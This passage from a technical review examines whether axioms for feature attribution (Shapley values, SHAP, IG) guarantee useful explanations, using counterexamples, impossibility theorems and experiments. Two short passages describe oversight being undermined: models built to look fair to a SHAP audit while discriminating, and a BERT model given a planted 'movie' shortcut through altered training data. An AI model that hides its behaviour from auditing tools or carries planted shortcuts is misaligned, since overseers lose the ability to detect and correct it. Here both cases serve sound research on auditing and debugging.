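*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan et al., 2026) proposes four axioms about stability. They require explanations to change little when the input changes slightly, when two features carry the same information, when developers update the model without much effect on its predictions, and when the data drift. The reliability score is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in an explanation. In the paper's experiments, SHAP and IG were often unstable.

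Stability can conflict with the older case for IG. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that on networks with ReLU or max units, IG's scores can change arbitrarily fast as the input changes. For example, with the minimum function, IG gives all the credit to x₁ at (1, 1.01) and all of it to x₂ at (1.01, 1), although the output is 1 at both points. The Shapley value gives each feature ½ at both points.

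Stability does not guarantee usefulness either. A method that gives every feature the same score for every input and every model gets a perfect reliability score because its output never changes, but an auditor can learn nothing from it. Sengupta and colleagues present their index as a complement to checks of whether an explanation is correct. Some of the most stable scores in their experiments came from general measures of statistical dependence between features and outputs, which do not explain individual predictions.

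## Counterexamples in which Shapley values obey the axioms and mislead

The uniqueness theorems are not about tasks, so a method could satisfy every axiom and still lead its user to a false conclusion. Several research groups have looked for such cases, mostly with Shapley values. They take a model small enough for exact computation and compare the scores with what the model plainly does. One such case is enough to refute a guarantee that the axioms prevent false conclusions, but we can't learn from hand-built cases, however many there are, how often the same thing happens with trained models.

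### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Suppose a bank approves every applicant with a high income and refuses everyone else. Let x₁ = 1 for a high income and x₂ = 1 for a postcode in a wealthy district. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores the postcode. Half of past applicants were (1, 1) and the other half (0, 0), so postcode and income always match. How much did the postcode contribute to the approval of an applicant with (1, 1)?

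*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) analyzes this function with both the conditional value function and a marginal one, which fills in the unknown features with values from random past cases.

| Known features | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A feature's Shapley value here is the average of what it adds in the two possible orders. With conditional averages, the postcode (x₂) adds ½ when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its value is ¼. The income (x₁) also gets ¼. With marginal averages, the postcode adds nothing in either order, and the income gets the full ½. The postcode would still get credit under conditional averages if it matched the income for only 90 per cent of applicants. The scores would then be 0.3 for income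 and 0.2 for the postcode.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the game from the model to explain why the conditional result appears to violate the dummy axiom. Shapley's theorem guarantees the axiom only for the game, where a dummy is a player who never changes the value of a group. The postcode does change it, because learning the postcode raises the average output from ½ to 1. In the model, a dummy is an input that never changes f, and the postcode is one. The axiom also holds for the model if the value function treats every ignored input as a player who adds nothing, which the marginal version does but the conditional version does not.

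Even with marginal averages, Shapley values can also give different scores to two features that the model treats identically. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each equals 1 or 2. If x₁ equals 2 in 90 per cent of cases and x₂ does in 50 per cent, their scores at (2, 2) are 0.1 and 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find the scores reasonable, because the value further from its average moves the output further from its average.

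They recommend marginal averages on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, so an input's effect is what happens when someone sets it by hand and leaves the other inputs alone. They also trained linear models on smartphone sensor data, using three randomly chosen features to predict a fourth. They took the correct attribution to be a feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean, and the marginal scores were closer to it than the conditional scores. But for a linear model, that product is the exact marginal Shapley value, so the test could hardly have favoured the conditional version.

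An auditor looking for discrimination may have reason to prefer conditional averages. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal averages a catch-22. If a lender's model uses postcode as a stand-in for race, conditional scores can give race some credit even though the model never reads it, which exposes the proxy. Marginal scores cannot do this, and they also depend on the model's outputs for combinations of features that never occur in reality. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved fairly on artificial combinations, so that a popular SHAP tool made them look fair.

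Conditional scores have another weakness: they depend on which features the auditor lists. Suppose a model approves only applicants with A = 1 and B = 1, where A and B are independent and each equals 1 for half of all applicants. For an approved applicant, both features score 0.375. If the auditor adds a feature C that always equals B, Kumar and colleagues' formulas give A a score of 0.417 and B and C 0.167 each. If B is a protected characteristic and C looks harmless, an auditor who lists C could report much less discrimination than one who doesn't, even though the model makes the same decisions.

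### Scores that misdirect the applicant

People sometimes want an explanation so that they can learn how to get a better result. Kumar and colleagues show how a Shapley value can mislead them, using a model of one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, which is the highest possible, so any change to x would lower it. Because the average output is 0, the feature's Shapley value is also 2. She knows that her x is above average and that it counted in her favour, and might reasonably conclude that raising it further would help.

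With only one feature, completeness alone determines the score, so every method that satisfies it and compares her with the average gives 2. The plain gradient violates completeness, but it gives 0 here, which correctly indicates that a small change will gain her nothing.

In Kumar and colleagues' second case, the model's output is the product of independent features that each average zero. The product also averages zero unless every feature is known, so the features always share the credit equally. With two features at 10 and 0.1, each scores ½, but adding 1 to the first raises the output by only 0.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 10. The equal scores reflect that the output depends on both features, but they are a poor guide to which one to change.

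Kumar and colleagues' objection to dividing credit at all is weaker. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature as the cause, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues think this preference conflicts with splitting credit among the three causes. But for a beetle with both mutations, compared with a baseline beetle with none of the three causes, the Shapley values are ⅔ for the temperature and ⅙ for each mutation, so the temperature still ranks first.

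### Choosing which features to keep

Developers also use Shapley values for feature selection, which means finding a small set of features that performs well. They commonly keep the features with the highest scores. *Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) argues that the axioms can work against this goal.

The first example is a taxi that passes the homes of passengers 1 and 2 on its way to passenger 3's. The fares are 3, 7 and 10, and a group pays the fare of whoever travels furthest. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6, which is a sensible way to split the bill. If the passengers are instead features and the fare is a model's performance, feature 3 alone achieves the full 10, and the other two add nothing to it. Their Shapley values are positive only because they improve performance in groups that leave out feature 3, and no developer would choose those groups.

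In the second example, feature 1 gives a performance of 0 alone, but adding it to either or both of the other features raises performance to the maximum of 10. Features 2 and 3 each give 7 alone, and also 7 together. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4, so a developer who keeps the two highest-scoring features chooses features 2 and 3 and gets a performance of 7. Keeping feature 1 and either of the others would have given 10.

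Fryer and colleagues trace the problem to completeness and linearity, which make the Shapley value an average over all groups of features, good and bad. Symmetry can also cause problems because two nearly identical features must get nearly equal scores, although a developer needs only one of them.

Their simulations suggest that the value function matters more than the axioms. In one, the outcome Y was the sum of three features plus noise, and a fourth feature, Z, was the same sum with separate noise. Once the three features are known, Z adds no information about Y. They trained a model on a million cases and averaged the absolute SHAP scores, which came to 1.4 for Z and 1.1 for each of the others. Keeping the three highest-scoring features would therefore discard one that Y depends on. SAGE, another Shapley method, uses a value function that measures how much the features reduce the model's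 error. It gave Z a score of 1 and the others 4 each. In a second simulation, SAGE again succeeded and SHAP failed. Both failed in a third, based on the example with scores of 2, 4 and 4. Since SHAP and SAGE share Shapley's axioms, the axioms cannot explain why SAGE did better.

The third simulation also gives a rough idea of how specific the conditions must be for Shapley values to mislead. Fryer and colleagues varied the strengths of the individual effects and the interactions across 6,561 datasets. With a measure of statistical fit as the value function, the misleading pattern appeared only in narrow bands, where the interactions were slightly stronger than the individual effects.

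### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes a broader critique based on logic. It starts from the abductive explanation, a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. A feature can be irrelevant to one prediction even though the model uses it for others, in which case the dummy axiom does not require its Shapley value to be zero.

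One of their examples can be read as a loan model with four yes-or-no features. The model refuses applicants with x₁ = 0 whose other three features are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) or (1, 0, 1), and approves everyone else. It therefore approves an applicant with (0, 0, 0, 1). Changing any one of her last three features would lead to a refusal, and together those three guarantee approval whatever x₁ is, so x₁ is irrelevant. Yet if all 16 inputs are equally likely, x₁ has the largest Shapley value in absolute size, at −0.172, while the other three features get 0.120 each.

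The negative score reflects the fact that x₁ = 0 rules out automatic approval and, before anything else is known, lowers the chance of approval from 13/16 to 5/8. But the applicant was approved despite having x₁ = 0, so a user who ranks the features by absolute score and takes the top one as the reason for the approval would be wrong.

The pattern also occurs with other numbers of features. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) presents a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature again has the largest score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that misleading yes-or-no models exist for any number of features above a small minimum.

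One possible objection is that these models are artificial, because they treat yes and no as the numbers 1 and 0 and jump abruptly between them. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, reply with models whose outputs are ordinary numbers. The simplest has four cases:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
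| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), the average output is ¾ with neither input known, 1 with only x₁ known, 1¼ with only x₂ known, and 1 with both known. Adding x₁ first raises the average by ¼, and adding it second lowers it by ¼, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding x₂ first raises the average by ½, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is ¼. But when x₁ is 1, the output is 1 regardless of x₂. Replacing the outputs at (0, 0) and (0, 1), which are −½ and 1½, with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α gives x₂ a Shapley value of α and leaves that of x₁ at 0, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

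Létoffé and colleagues also build a model with the same scores that is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Its features range from 0 to 2, and its output is exactly 1 whenever x₁ is 1. They sketch a construction for models with as many derivatives as one likes, so smoothness does not prevent Shapley values from misleading. For positive α, the slope of the continuous model at (1, 1) is at least 1 in the direction of x₁ and 0 in the direction of x₂. A method that uses only slopes, and so lacks completeness and sensitivity, would rank these two features correctly.

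### Is relevance the right standard?

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, call a score misleading when it disagrees with their definition of relevance. A defender of SHAP need not accept that standard. Relevance is a yes-or-no property that concerns guarantees over every possible input, including inputs that never occur, while the Shapley value measures how far each feature moves an average. The two can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. For the applicant with (0, 0, 0, 1), relevance correctly identifies the features whose change would cost her the loan, but it does not show that x₁ = 0 put her at a disadvantage.

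In the 2025 paper, Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but change the value function. In their main proposal, a group of features is worth 1 if holding them at their current values guarantees essentially the same output, and 0 otherwise. In the four-case model, x₁ alone is worth 1 and x₂ alone is worth 0, so the corrected scores are 1 and 0. They prove that a corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

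The scores in this example depend on the threshold for "essentially the same". The paper sets it at 0.5, so a change from 1 to 1½ counts as no change. Holding x₂ at 1 would then also guarantee the output, and both features would score ½. The intended scores of 1 and 0 require a threshold below 0.5.

The corrected scores satisfy Shapley's axioms in the new game, but not all of those axioms carry over to the model. Dummy does, because a feature the model ignores is never relevant. Completeness fails because it requires the scores to sum to the model's output minus its average, which is ¼ in the example, and the corrected scores always sum to 1 (unless the output is essentially the same for every input). Linearity fails too, since doubling a model's output should double the scores, but their sum stays at 1. The correction gives up these two axioms to gain a property that its designers value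 more.

Computing the corrected scores is also NP-hard, even for some restricted classifiers whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed efficiently, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Létoffé and colleagues offer a variant that needs less computation. It runs the SHAP software on a yes-or-no version of the model, which records only whether the output stays the same. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the variant did so for none. They do not claim that the variant always avoids the problem, and the test measures agreement with relevance rather than success at any task.

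### How common the problem is

The best available counts come from *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, which examines all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7 per cent of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. The rate for a single explanation is lower because each function has 16 inputs. The paper's totals imply that the misranking occurs in about 10 per cent of all combinations of function and input. Every irrelevant feature outranks every relevant one in just over 1,500 of the more than one million combinations.

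Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public datasets with six to ten yes-or-no features. The share of inputs with a misranking ranged from 3.1 per cent to 59.4 per cent. Such a wide range among six small models gives little basis for predicting the rate in another small model, let alone in a large neural network. The calculations also treat all inputs as possible and equally likely, whereas most of a bank's real applicants share a few combinations of features.

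On the same six datasets, the SHAP software ranked the features in the same order as the exact Shapley values for only 3.5 per cent of inputs. Its users would therefore usually have seen a ranking that differed from the exact one, whether or not the exact one was misleading.

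## Impossibility results for complete and linear methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on all methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, whereas a counterexample shows only that one method can mislead about one model. If the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, such as neural networks, the scores from these methods cannot guarantee better than random guessing about how the model behaves near the input. The theorem covers IG and SHAP but not the plain gradient, which violates completeness.

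The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what a user can infer from the scores of complete and linear methods. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, wrongly describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. IG and SHAP have both properties, as Bilodeau and colleagues prove in an appendix.

### Attributions as evidence in a statistical test

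Suppose the bank's auditor wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. Her null hypothesis is that the model's output rises with income near this applicant, and her alternative is that it falls. She must decide whether to reject the null using no information about the model except the attribution. Any rule she might follow, including a randomized one, is a function that maps the attribution scores to a probability of rejecting the null.

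Two rates measure how good a rule is. The true-negative rate is the probability that she keeps the null when it is true, and the true-positive rate is the probability that she rejects it when the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate each rate for the worst model that fits the hypothesis, because the auditor doesn't know which model she faces. If she ignores the scores and rejects with probability τ, her rates are 1 − τ and τ, which sum to 1. They call every such rule random guessing. Their theorem is that for any complete and linear method, and any rule based on its scores,

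true-negative rate ≤ 1 − true-positive rate

No rule that uses the scores can therefore beat one that ignores them on this measure.

Completeness has its usual meaning here, with the model's output compared to its average over the baseline distribution. Linearity has a special meaning: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), then feature j must get the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. Any method that satisfies the usual linearity axiom, dummy and completeness has this property, because it can explain each function separately.

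The theorem therefore covers SHAP with marginal averages and every monotone path method, including the smallest-change-first rule. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional averages but did not prove one. DeepLIFT falls outside the framework, which assumes that scores depend only on the function the model computes.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some probability outside the range the auditor asks about, which is incomes within some distance δ of the applicant's. If past applicants serve as the baseline, one person with a sufficiently different income is enough. Second, the class of possible models must include those that follow either hypothesis inside the range and straight lines outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition because they can represent any piecewise-linear function. The theorem does not apply to linear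 models because they fail the second assumption.

### One score, opposite behaviours

If a model has a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, every method that satisfies completeness gives that feature a score of f(1) − f(0).

| Model | Output | Score at 1 | Gradient at 1 | Effect of a small increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 1 | −1 | Output falls |
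| C | 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
| D | 1 − x up to 0.5, then x | 0 | 1 | Output rises |

Models A and B both get a score of 1, but raising x raises the output of A and lowers that of B, so an auditor could tell them apart by the gradient. If she sees only the score and rejects the null with probability r when it is 1, she must do so for both models. She then keeps the null with probability 1 − r when the model is A and rejects it with probability r when the model is B, so her two rates sum to at most 1.

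The general proof constructs such pairs from any model behaviour between 0.5 and 1.5 and any score φ. It sets f(0) to f(1) − φ and joins that point to the value at 0.5 with a straight line. Completeness then forces the score to be φ. Applying this construction to the behaviour 2 − x with a target score of 1 gives model B. Model A's local behaviour would get a score of −4 if f(0) were 5 and a straight line joined that point to 0.5 at x = 0.5.

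If the baseline is a distribution, the proof adjusts the slope of the outer line until the average output has the required value. With several features, it uses a sum of one-feature functions, so linearity reduces each score to the one-feature case. Every feature can even score zero in both models, so looking at the whole list of scores doesn't help either. In a poster on the work, Bilodeau and colleagues explain that for every model a rule gets right, there is an equally simple model that it gets wrong.

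They also claim that the gradient is fully reliable for small enough changes, with both rates equal to 1. Their proposition uses one range of changes for a whole class of models, but in the proof the range depends on the model. In a rich class no single range works. For any range, some model is flat at the input and turns steeply just inside the range, so its gradient is zero, like that of a constant model. The gradient is reliable only when the change is small compared with the distance to the model's nearest sharp turn. IG and SHAP can fail even then, because A and B have the same score however small the change is.

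### Recourse, spurious features and a clinical trial

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two tasks. The first is recourse, which means finding changes a person could make to get a better decision. In the simplest case, the person needs to know whether to raise or lower a feature, and models A and B show that a complete and linear method may not tell them. The second is finding spurious features, where an auditor asks whether small changes to a feature, such as the pixels of a watermark, affect the output. Model C has a score of 1 although small changes to the feature do not affect its output, and model D has a score of 0 although they do.

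The formal definition of the second task is flawed because it tests whether the output is zero rather than whether it changes. A model with a constant output of 0.1 would count as responding to the feature. The conclusion still holds, because the main theorem covers any pair of behaviours, including a flat output and a sloping one.

Their example of a risky inference comes from medicine. Ruishan Liu and colleagues built Trial Pathfinder, a tool that uses health records to simulate cancer trials with different eligibility rules. For each set of rules, it estimates a hazard ratio, which compares the death rate of treated patients with that of a comparison group. The tool then computes a Shapley value for each rule from the hazard ratios under all combinations of rules, as *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains. Liu and colleagues took a value near zero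 to mean that the rule had no effect.

That inference can fail. Suppose the hazard ratio is 0.8 with neither of two rules in force, 0.7 with either one alone, and 0.8 with both. Each rule lowers the ratio by 0.1 when it comes first and raises it by 0.1 when it comes second, so both Shapley values are zero. The same kind of cancellation occurs here even though the theorem does not strictly apply. Its proof needs features that take more than a few values, and a rule is either in force or not.

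The study's practical conclusion has better support than the inference from Shapley values, because simulating trials with relaxed rules tests the proposal directly. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, these simulated trials had twice as many eligible patients and a hazard ratio lower by 0.05. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* also cites a simulation in which hazard ratios varied little across combinations of lung-cancer trial rules, which makes large effects that cancel out less likely.

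### How often the sign is wrong

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the score has the wrong sign across a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input is 1. If n = 2 and the baseline is spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the score is 0.25a − 1, which is positive only if a is greater than 4. The slope at the input is 2a − 1, which is positive whenever a is greater than ½. When a is between ½ and 4, which happens 31 per cent of the time, the score is therefore negative even though raising x would raise the output. For any n of at least 2 and any baseline on which xⁿ averages between ½ and 1, they found that the sign is wrong between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

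The proof also assumes that the baseline averages zero, a condition the proposition omits. If the baseline is instead a single point at 0.9, with n = 2, the signs disagree only about 1 per cent of the time. A baseline that close to the input makes the score nearly a measure of local change, so the 25 per cent figure depends on a distant baseline as well as on the axioms.

### Experiments on trained networks

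The theorem leaves open whether networks trained on real data behave like models A and B. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and abalone age) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained the networks' outputs on 20 test examples.

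The researchers found the correct answers by running the networks on altered copies of each example. For each feature, they made 20 copies and shifted that feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction. In the recourse task, the correct answer was whether the average output was higher for upward shifts than for downward ones. In the spurious-feature task, it was whether the output varied more than in 80 per cent of comparable cases from other examples. They then tried to predict these answers from the attribution, taking a score above a threshold to mean that the output rises with the feature, and a score of large absolute size to mean that the feature matters. They tried 40 thresholds to trace the trade-off between the two error rates.

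SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than chance. On the images, every method was close to chance. Results were similar for shifts from 1 to 50 per cent.

IG and SHAP, which satisfy completeness in their exact forms, performed worse in the study than the three local methods, which do not. Completeness may not explain the difference, because the gradient also differs from IG in other ways: it has no baseline and does not multiply by the feature's distance from a baseline. The study did not include gradient times input, which would have been the closest match for IG among methods that violate completeness.

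That multiplication creates a problem for the recourse test. In the bank's linear model, the refused applicant's income scored −0.1 because it was 10 below the average. The experimenters' rule treats a positive score as a sign that raising the feature raises the output, so her negative score would wrongly imply that more income hurts her. Dividing −0.1 by the difference of −10 would recover the correct coefficient of 0.01, but the rule omits this step. Any feature below the baseline has this problem, even in a perfectly linear model. SHAP used the training data as its baseline, and one of the two IG baselines was the average of the data.

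The other IG baseline set every feature to its minimum, which avoids the problem because no feature can fall below the baseline. IG generally did better with this baseline but often remained near chance. Misreading the scores therefore does not fully explain the poor results, although the experiments probably understate what a careful user could learn from SHAP and from IG with an average baseline.

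The image results provide little evidence about axioms, because methods that satisfy completeness and methods that violate it both failed. The experimenters treated single pixels as features, and a small change to one pixel rarely has much effect on a network's output. They suggest that the tabular networks were simpler, which would make the gradient a better guide to their behaviour over a wider range.

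### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no attribution. To learn whether small changes to a feature affect the output, make some small changes and run the model. Their test draws n random points within the range and concludes that the feature matters if the output moves at any of them. It never raises a false alarm. If the model's output changes at most L times as fast as its input, they give the true-positive rate for p features changed together as

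1 − (1 − (2ε / Lδ)ᵖ)ⁿ

where δ is the size of the range and ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting.

Their example is a ten-pixel watermark. With L = 1, pixel changes of up to 5 per cent, and an output change of 1 per cent, they report that roughly 20,000 evaluations give a true-positive rate above 90 per cent. But each draw succeeds with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, so the formula gives 88 per cent at 20,000 evaluations and reaches 90 per cent at about 22,000.

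The formula also underestimates the number of evaluations needed in the worst case, because it assumes that the region where the output changes lies wholly inside the range that the test samples. If the region sits in a corner, where all ten pixels are near their limits, the chance of hitting it on each draw falls to 0.2¹⁰ and the test needs about 22 million evaluations. With these numbers, a grid of three evenly spaced values per pixel is fine enough to detect any such change with certainty, and it takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 evaluations.

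Most of those evaluations come from testing the pixels jointly. With the same grid, testing one feature takes three evaluations and testing ten features one at a time takes thirty, although testing them separately would miss an effect that appears only when several features change together. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any joint test that works on all models of this kind, the number of evaluations must grow exponentially with the number of features.

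Their SHAP estimates on tabular data averaged over 100 background cases and 500 groups of features, which implies up to 50,000 evaluations per example, while the correct answers took 20 evaluations per feature. An auditor who has a precise question about one feature and can run the model would do better to query it directly. The main weakness of this approach is that it needs a value for L. Trained networks can have steep slopes that nobody has measured, so a sharp spike could lie between the points the auditor tests.

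### How far the theorem counts against the axioms

One objection to the worst-case standard is that a rule could succeed on nearly every model, fail on a single contrived pair, and still count as random guessing. Other explanations fail by a similar standard. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. Complexity here is roughly how well the set can fit random labels. They prove that when the model could be any differentiable function, neither gradients nor counterfactual explanations (similar inputs that would have received a different decision) are informative. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

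Each explanation becomes informative when the models are simple enough, as gradients do for models with small slopes and low curvature, and SHAP does for shallow trees. A developer can also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds across a region around the input. Gradients need such conditions even though they violate completeness, so violating completeness does not protect a method from worst-case failure. Bilodeau and colleagues' result is stronger in one respect, because it shows that complete and linear methods can fail even for arbitrarily small changes to the input, where the gradient succeeds.

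Another objection is that the auditor is using the scores to answer the wrong question. IG and SHAP compare an output with a baseline, and for both A and B, moving x from 0 to 1 raised the output by 1. The theorem shows that this increase does not determine the slope at 1, but that does not make the scores wrong about the increase.

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) develop the point into a theorem. They show that eight common methods all fit a simple model to the complex one, but differ in where they fit it and how they measure error. SmoothGrad fits it in the region around the input, IG along the line from the baseline to the input, and SHAP on combinations in which some features take baseline values. They prove that unless the complex model is itself simple, an explanation that fits well in one region must fit badly in some other region. For example,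 sin(πx) is 0 at both the input 1 and the baseline 0, so SHAP and IG give a score of 0, although the slope at the input is −π.

Han and colleagues tested the idea on a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely affect the output if the ranking is good. When they replaced the features with zero, SHAP, IG, LIME and gradient times input were among the best methods. When they added small random noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad were best. These tests measure faithfulness rather than performance on oversight tasks, but they do bear on completeness. Gradient times input violates completeness and IG satisfies it, yet both were among the best methods in the first test and neither was in the second. The best methods in each test differed from the rest in the kind of change they describe, and completeness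 made no visible difference.

This objection defends the methods well but does little to defend how people use them. The reading of the clinical-trial values shows that many users treat a score as a guide to what a change would do. The earlier case of the two credit ratings also showed that the axioms don't guarantee a correct answer to every question about the baseline.

A defender could also point to structure in trained models. Training may rarely produce networks like B, and a network that is nearly linear around both the input and the baseline leaves little room for a misleading score. The only direct evidence here comes from the experiments, which suggest that small tabular networks have enough structure to help local methods but often not enough to help IG, even with the baseline that gives it the right signs. Extending that finding to much larger models would require testing them.

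### Completeness against local consistency

The earliest of the related theorems also involves completeness. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) consider piecewise-linear models, which apply one linear formula in each region of the input space. They define two properties. Weak dependence means that the scores depend only on the formula that applies to the input, so they stay the same throughout a region. Completeness, in a looser sense than usual, means that the output can be computed from the scores and the input. They prove that no method that gives one score per feature can satisfy both in general. A linear formula with D features has D weights and a constant, and D scores that stay fixed across the region cannot encode all D + 1 numbers.

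Their example uses the formula x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and an output of 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives the following scores:

- At (1.5, 1.5), the scores are 2.5 and 3.5, so x₂ seems more important.
- At (2, 2), they are 4 and 4.
- At (4, 4), they are 10 and 6, so x₁ seems more important.

The same formula applies at all three points, and the output is three times as responsive to x₁ as to the other feature. IG's ranking changes because the share of its path in the first region changes. The Shapley value gives the two features equal scores at all three points because the output is 0 whenever only one of them is present.

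Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by scoring the network's internal constants as well as its features. In a ReLU network, the gradient times the input plus the corresponding terms for the constants equals the output. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the input gets a score of 0 and the leading constant gets the full 1. This method satisfies both of their properties but violates implementation invariance, since two networks can compute the same function with different constants. The scores may also disappoint a user who wanted to know about the input.

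### Recourse against stability

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves, without assuming completeness, that for some continuous models no attribution method can meet two seemingly modest requirements at once. The first is that whenever a person could get a sufficiently better outcome by a change within her reach, the attribution should point in a direction that achieves it. The second is that the attribution should be continuous, so that people with nearly identical features do not get very different advice.

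The function x² shows why a continuous attribution can't always show which way to move an input. Suppose someone can move x by at most 1, wants to raise the output by at least 0.5, and uses the attribution's sign to choose a direction. If x is below −0.25, only moving left works, so the attribution must be negative. If x is above 0.25, only moving right works, so it must be positive. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though either would work. SmoothGrad gives 2x for this function, so this happens at x = 0.

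Fokkema and colleagues found the same failure with a model that accepts profile photographs if the person stands out from the background. The model squares the difference in average brightness between the two, so it has the same shape as x². For one rejected photograph, the gradient methods, SHAP and LIME all gave flat maps, from which the user could not learn what to change, although darkening the background would have got the photograph accepted.

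This theorem applies to every attribution method, whatever its axioms, but the conflict arises only where the best advice switches direction. Bilodeau and colleagues' result covers fewer methods but can apply at any input. The theorem also bears on the stability axioms that Sengupta and colleagues proposed, because a method that never changes its advice abruptly must sometimes fail to give any. Fokkema and colleagues would give up stability first when the purpose is recourse. They also suggest offering people a set of options instead of a single direction, so that the advice need not jump from one direction to another.

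### Rankings of features that carry the same information

Caraker and colleagues use "complete" differently in their result that no feature ranking is faithful, stable and complete under collinearity. Collinear features are strongly correlated, as income and debt-to-income ratio often are. A ranking is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, which they distinguish in a footnote from the axiom about sums. A faithful ranking matches a given model's importance scores, and a stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.

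The proof takes four lines. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income than on the debt ratio, and another produces a model that does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other. A stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is wrong for one of them. The argument does not use completeness in the Shapley sense, linearity or any other attribution axiom, so it applies whether or not a method satisfies them.

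Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, so the logic is secure. They also surveyed 77 public datasets to see how often training runs disagree in this way, and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of them. The basic form of their formula for how far boosted decision trees favour one of two similar features overestimates the ratio at a correlation of 0.9. It predicts 5.3, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. They add a correction factor for this, and the core theorem does not depend on the formula.

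Their remedy is to train many models, average the importance scores and report ties between features that the average cannot separate. They report that averaging over 25 models brings the rate of reversals below 1 per cent. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter for predicting an outcome. But an auditor usually has to judge the one model that a bank has deployed, and the average could hide that model's reliance on the more troubling of two tied features.

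## Experiments with planted bugs and known answers

Bilodeau and colleagues worked out the right answers for their networks by running them on altered inputs. An experimenter can also create the right answer by building a fault into a model and then checking which attribution methods reveal it. Knowing about the fault in advance usually lets the experimenter tell a faulty explanation from a faulty model. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms partly because they could not make that distinction.

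### Planting a fault and checking that the model uses it

The usual way to plant a fault is to alter the training data. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, took sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative and deleted every negative sentence that contained the word "movie", so that the word appeared only in positive sentences. They trained BERT, an early language model, on the remaining data and tested it on sentences containing "movie". It got 47.5 per cent right, no better than a coin toss, which is evidence that it had learned the shortcut of treating "movie" as a sign of a positive review, even though the shortcut affected fewer than 3.3 per cent of sentences.

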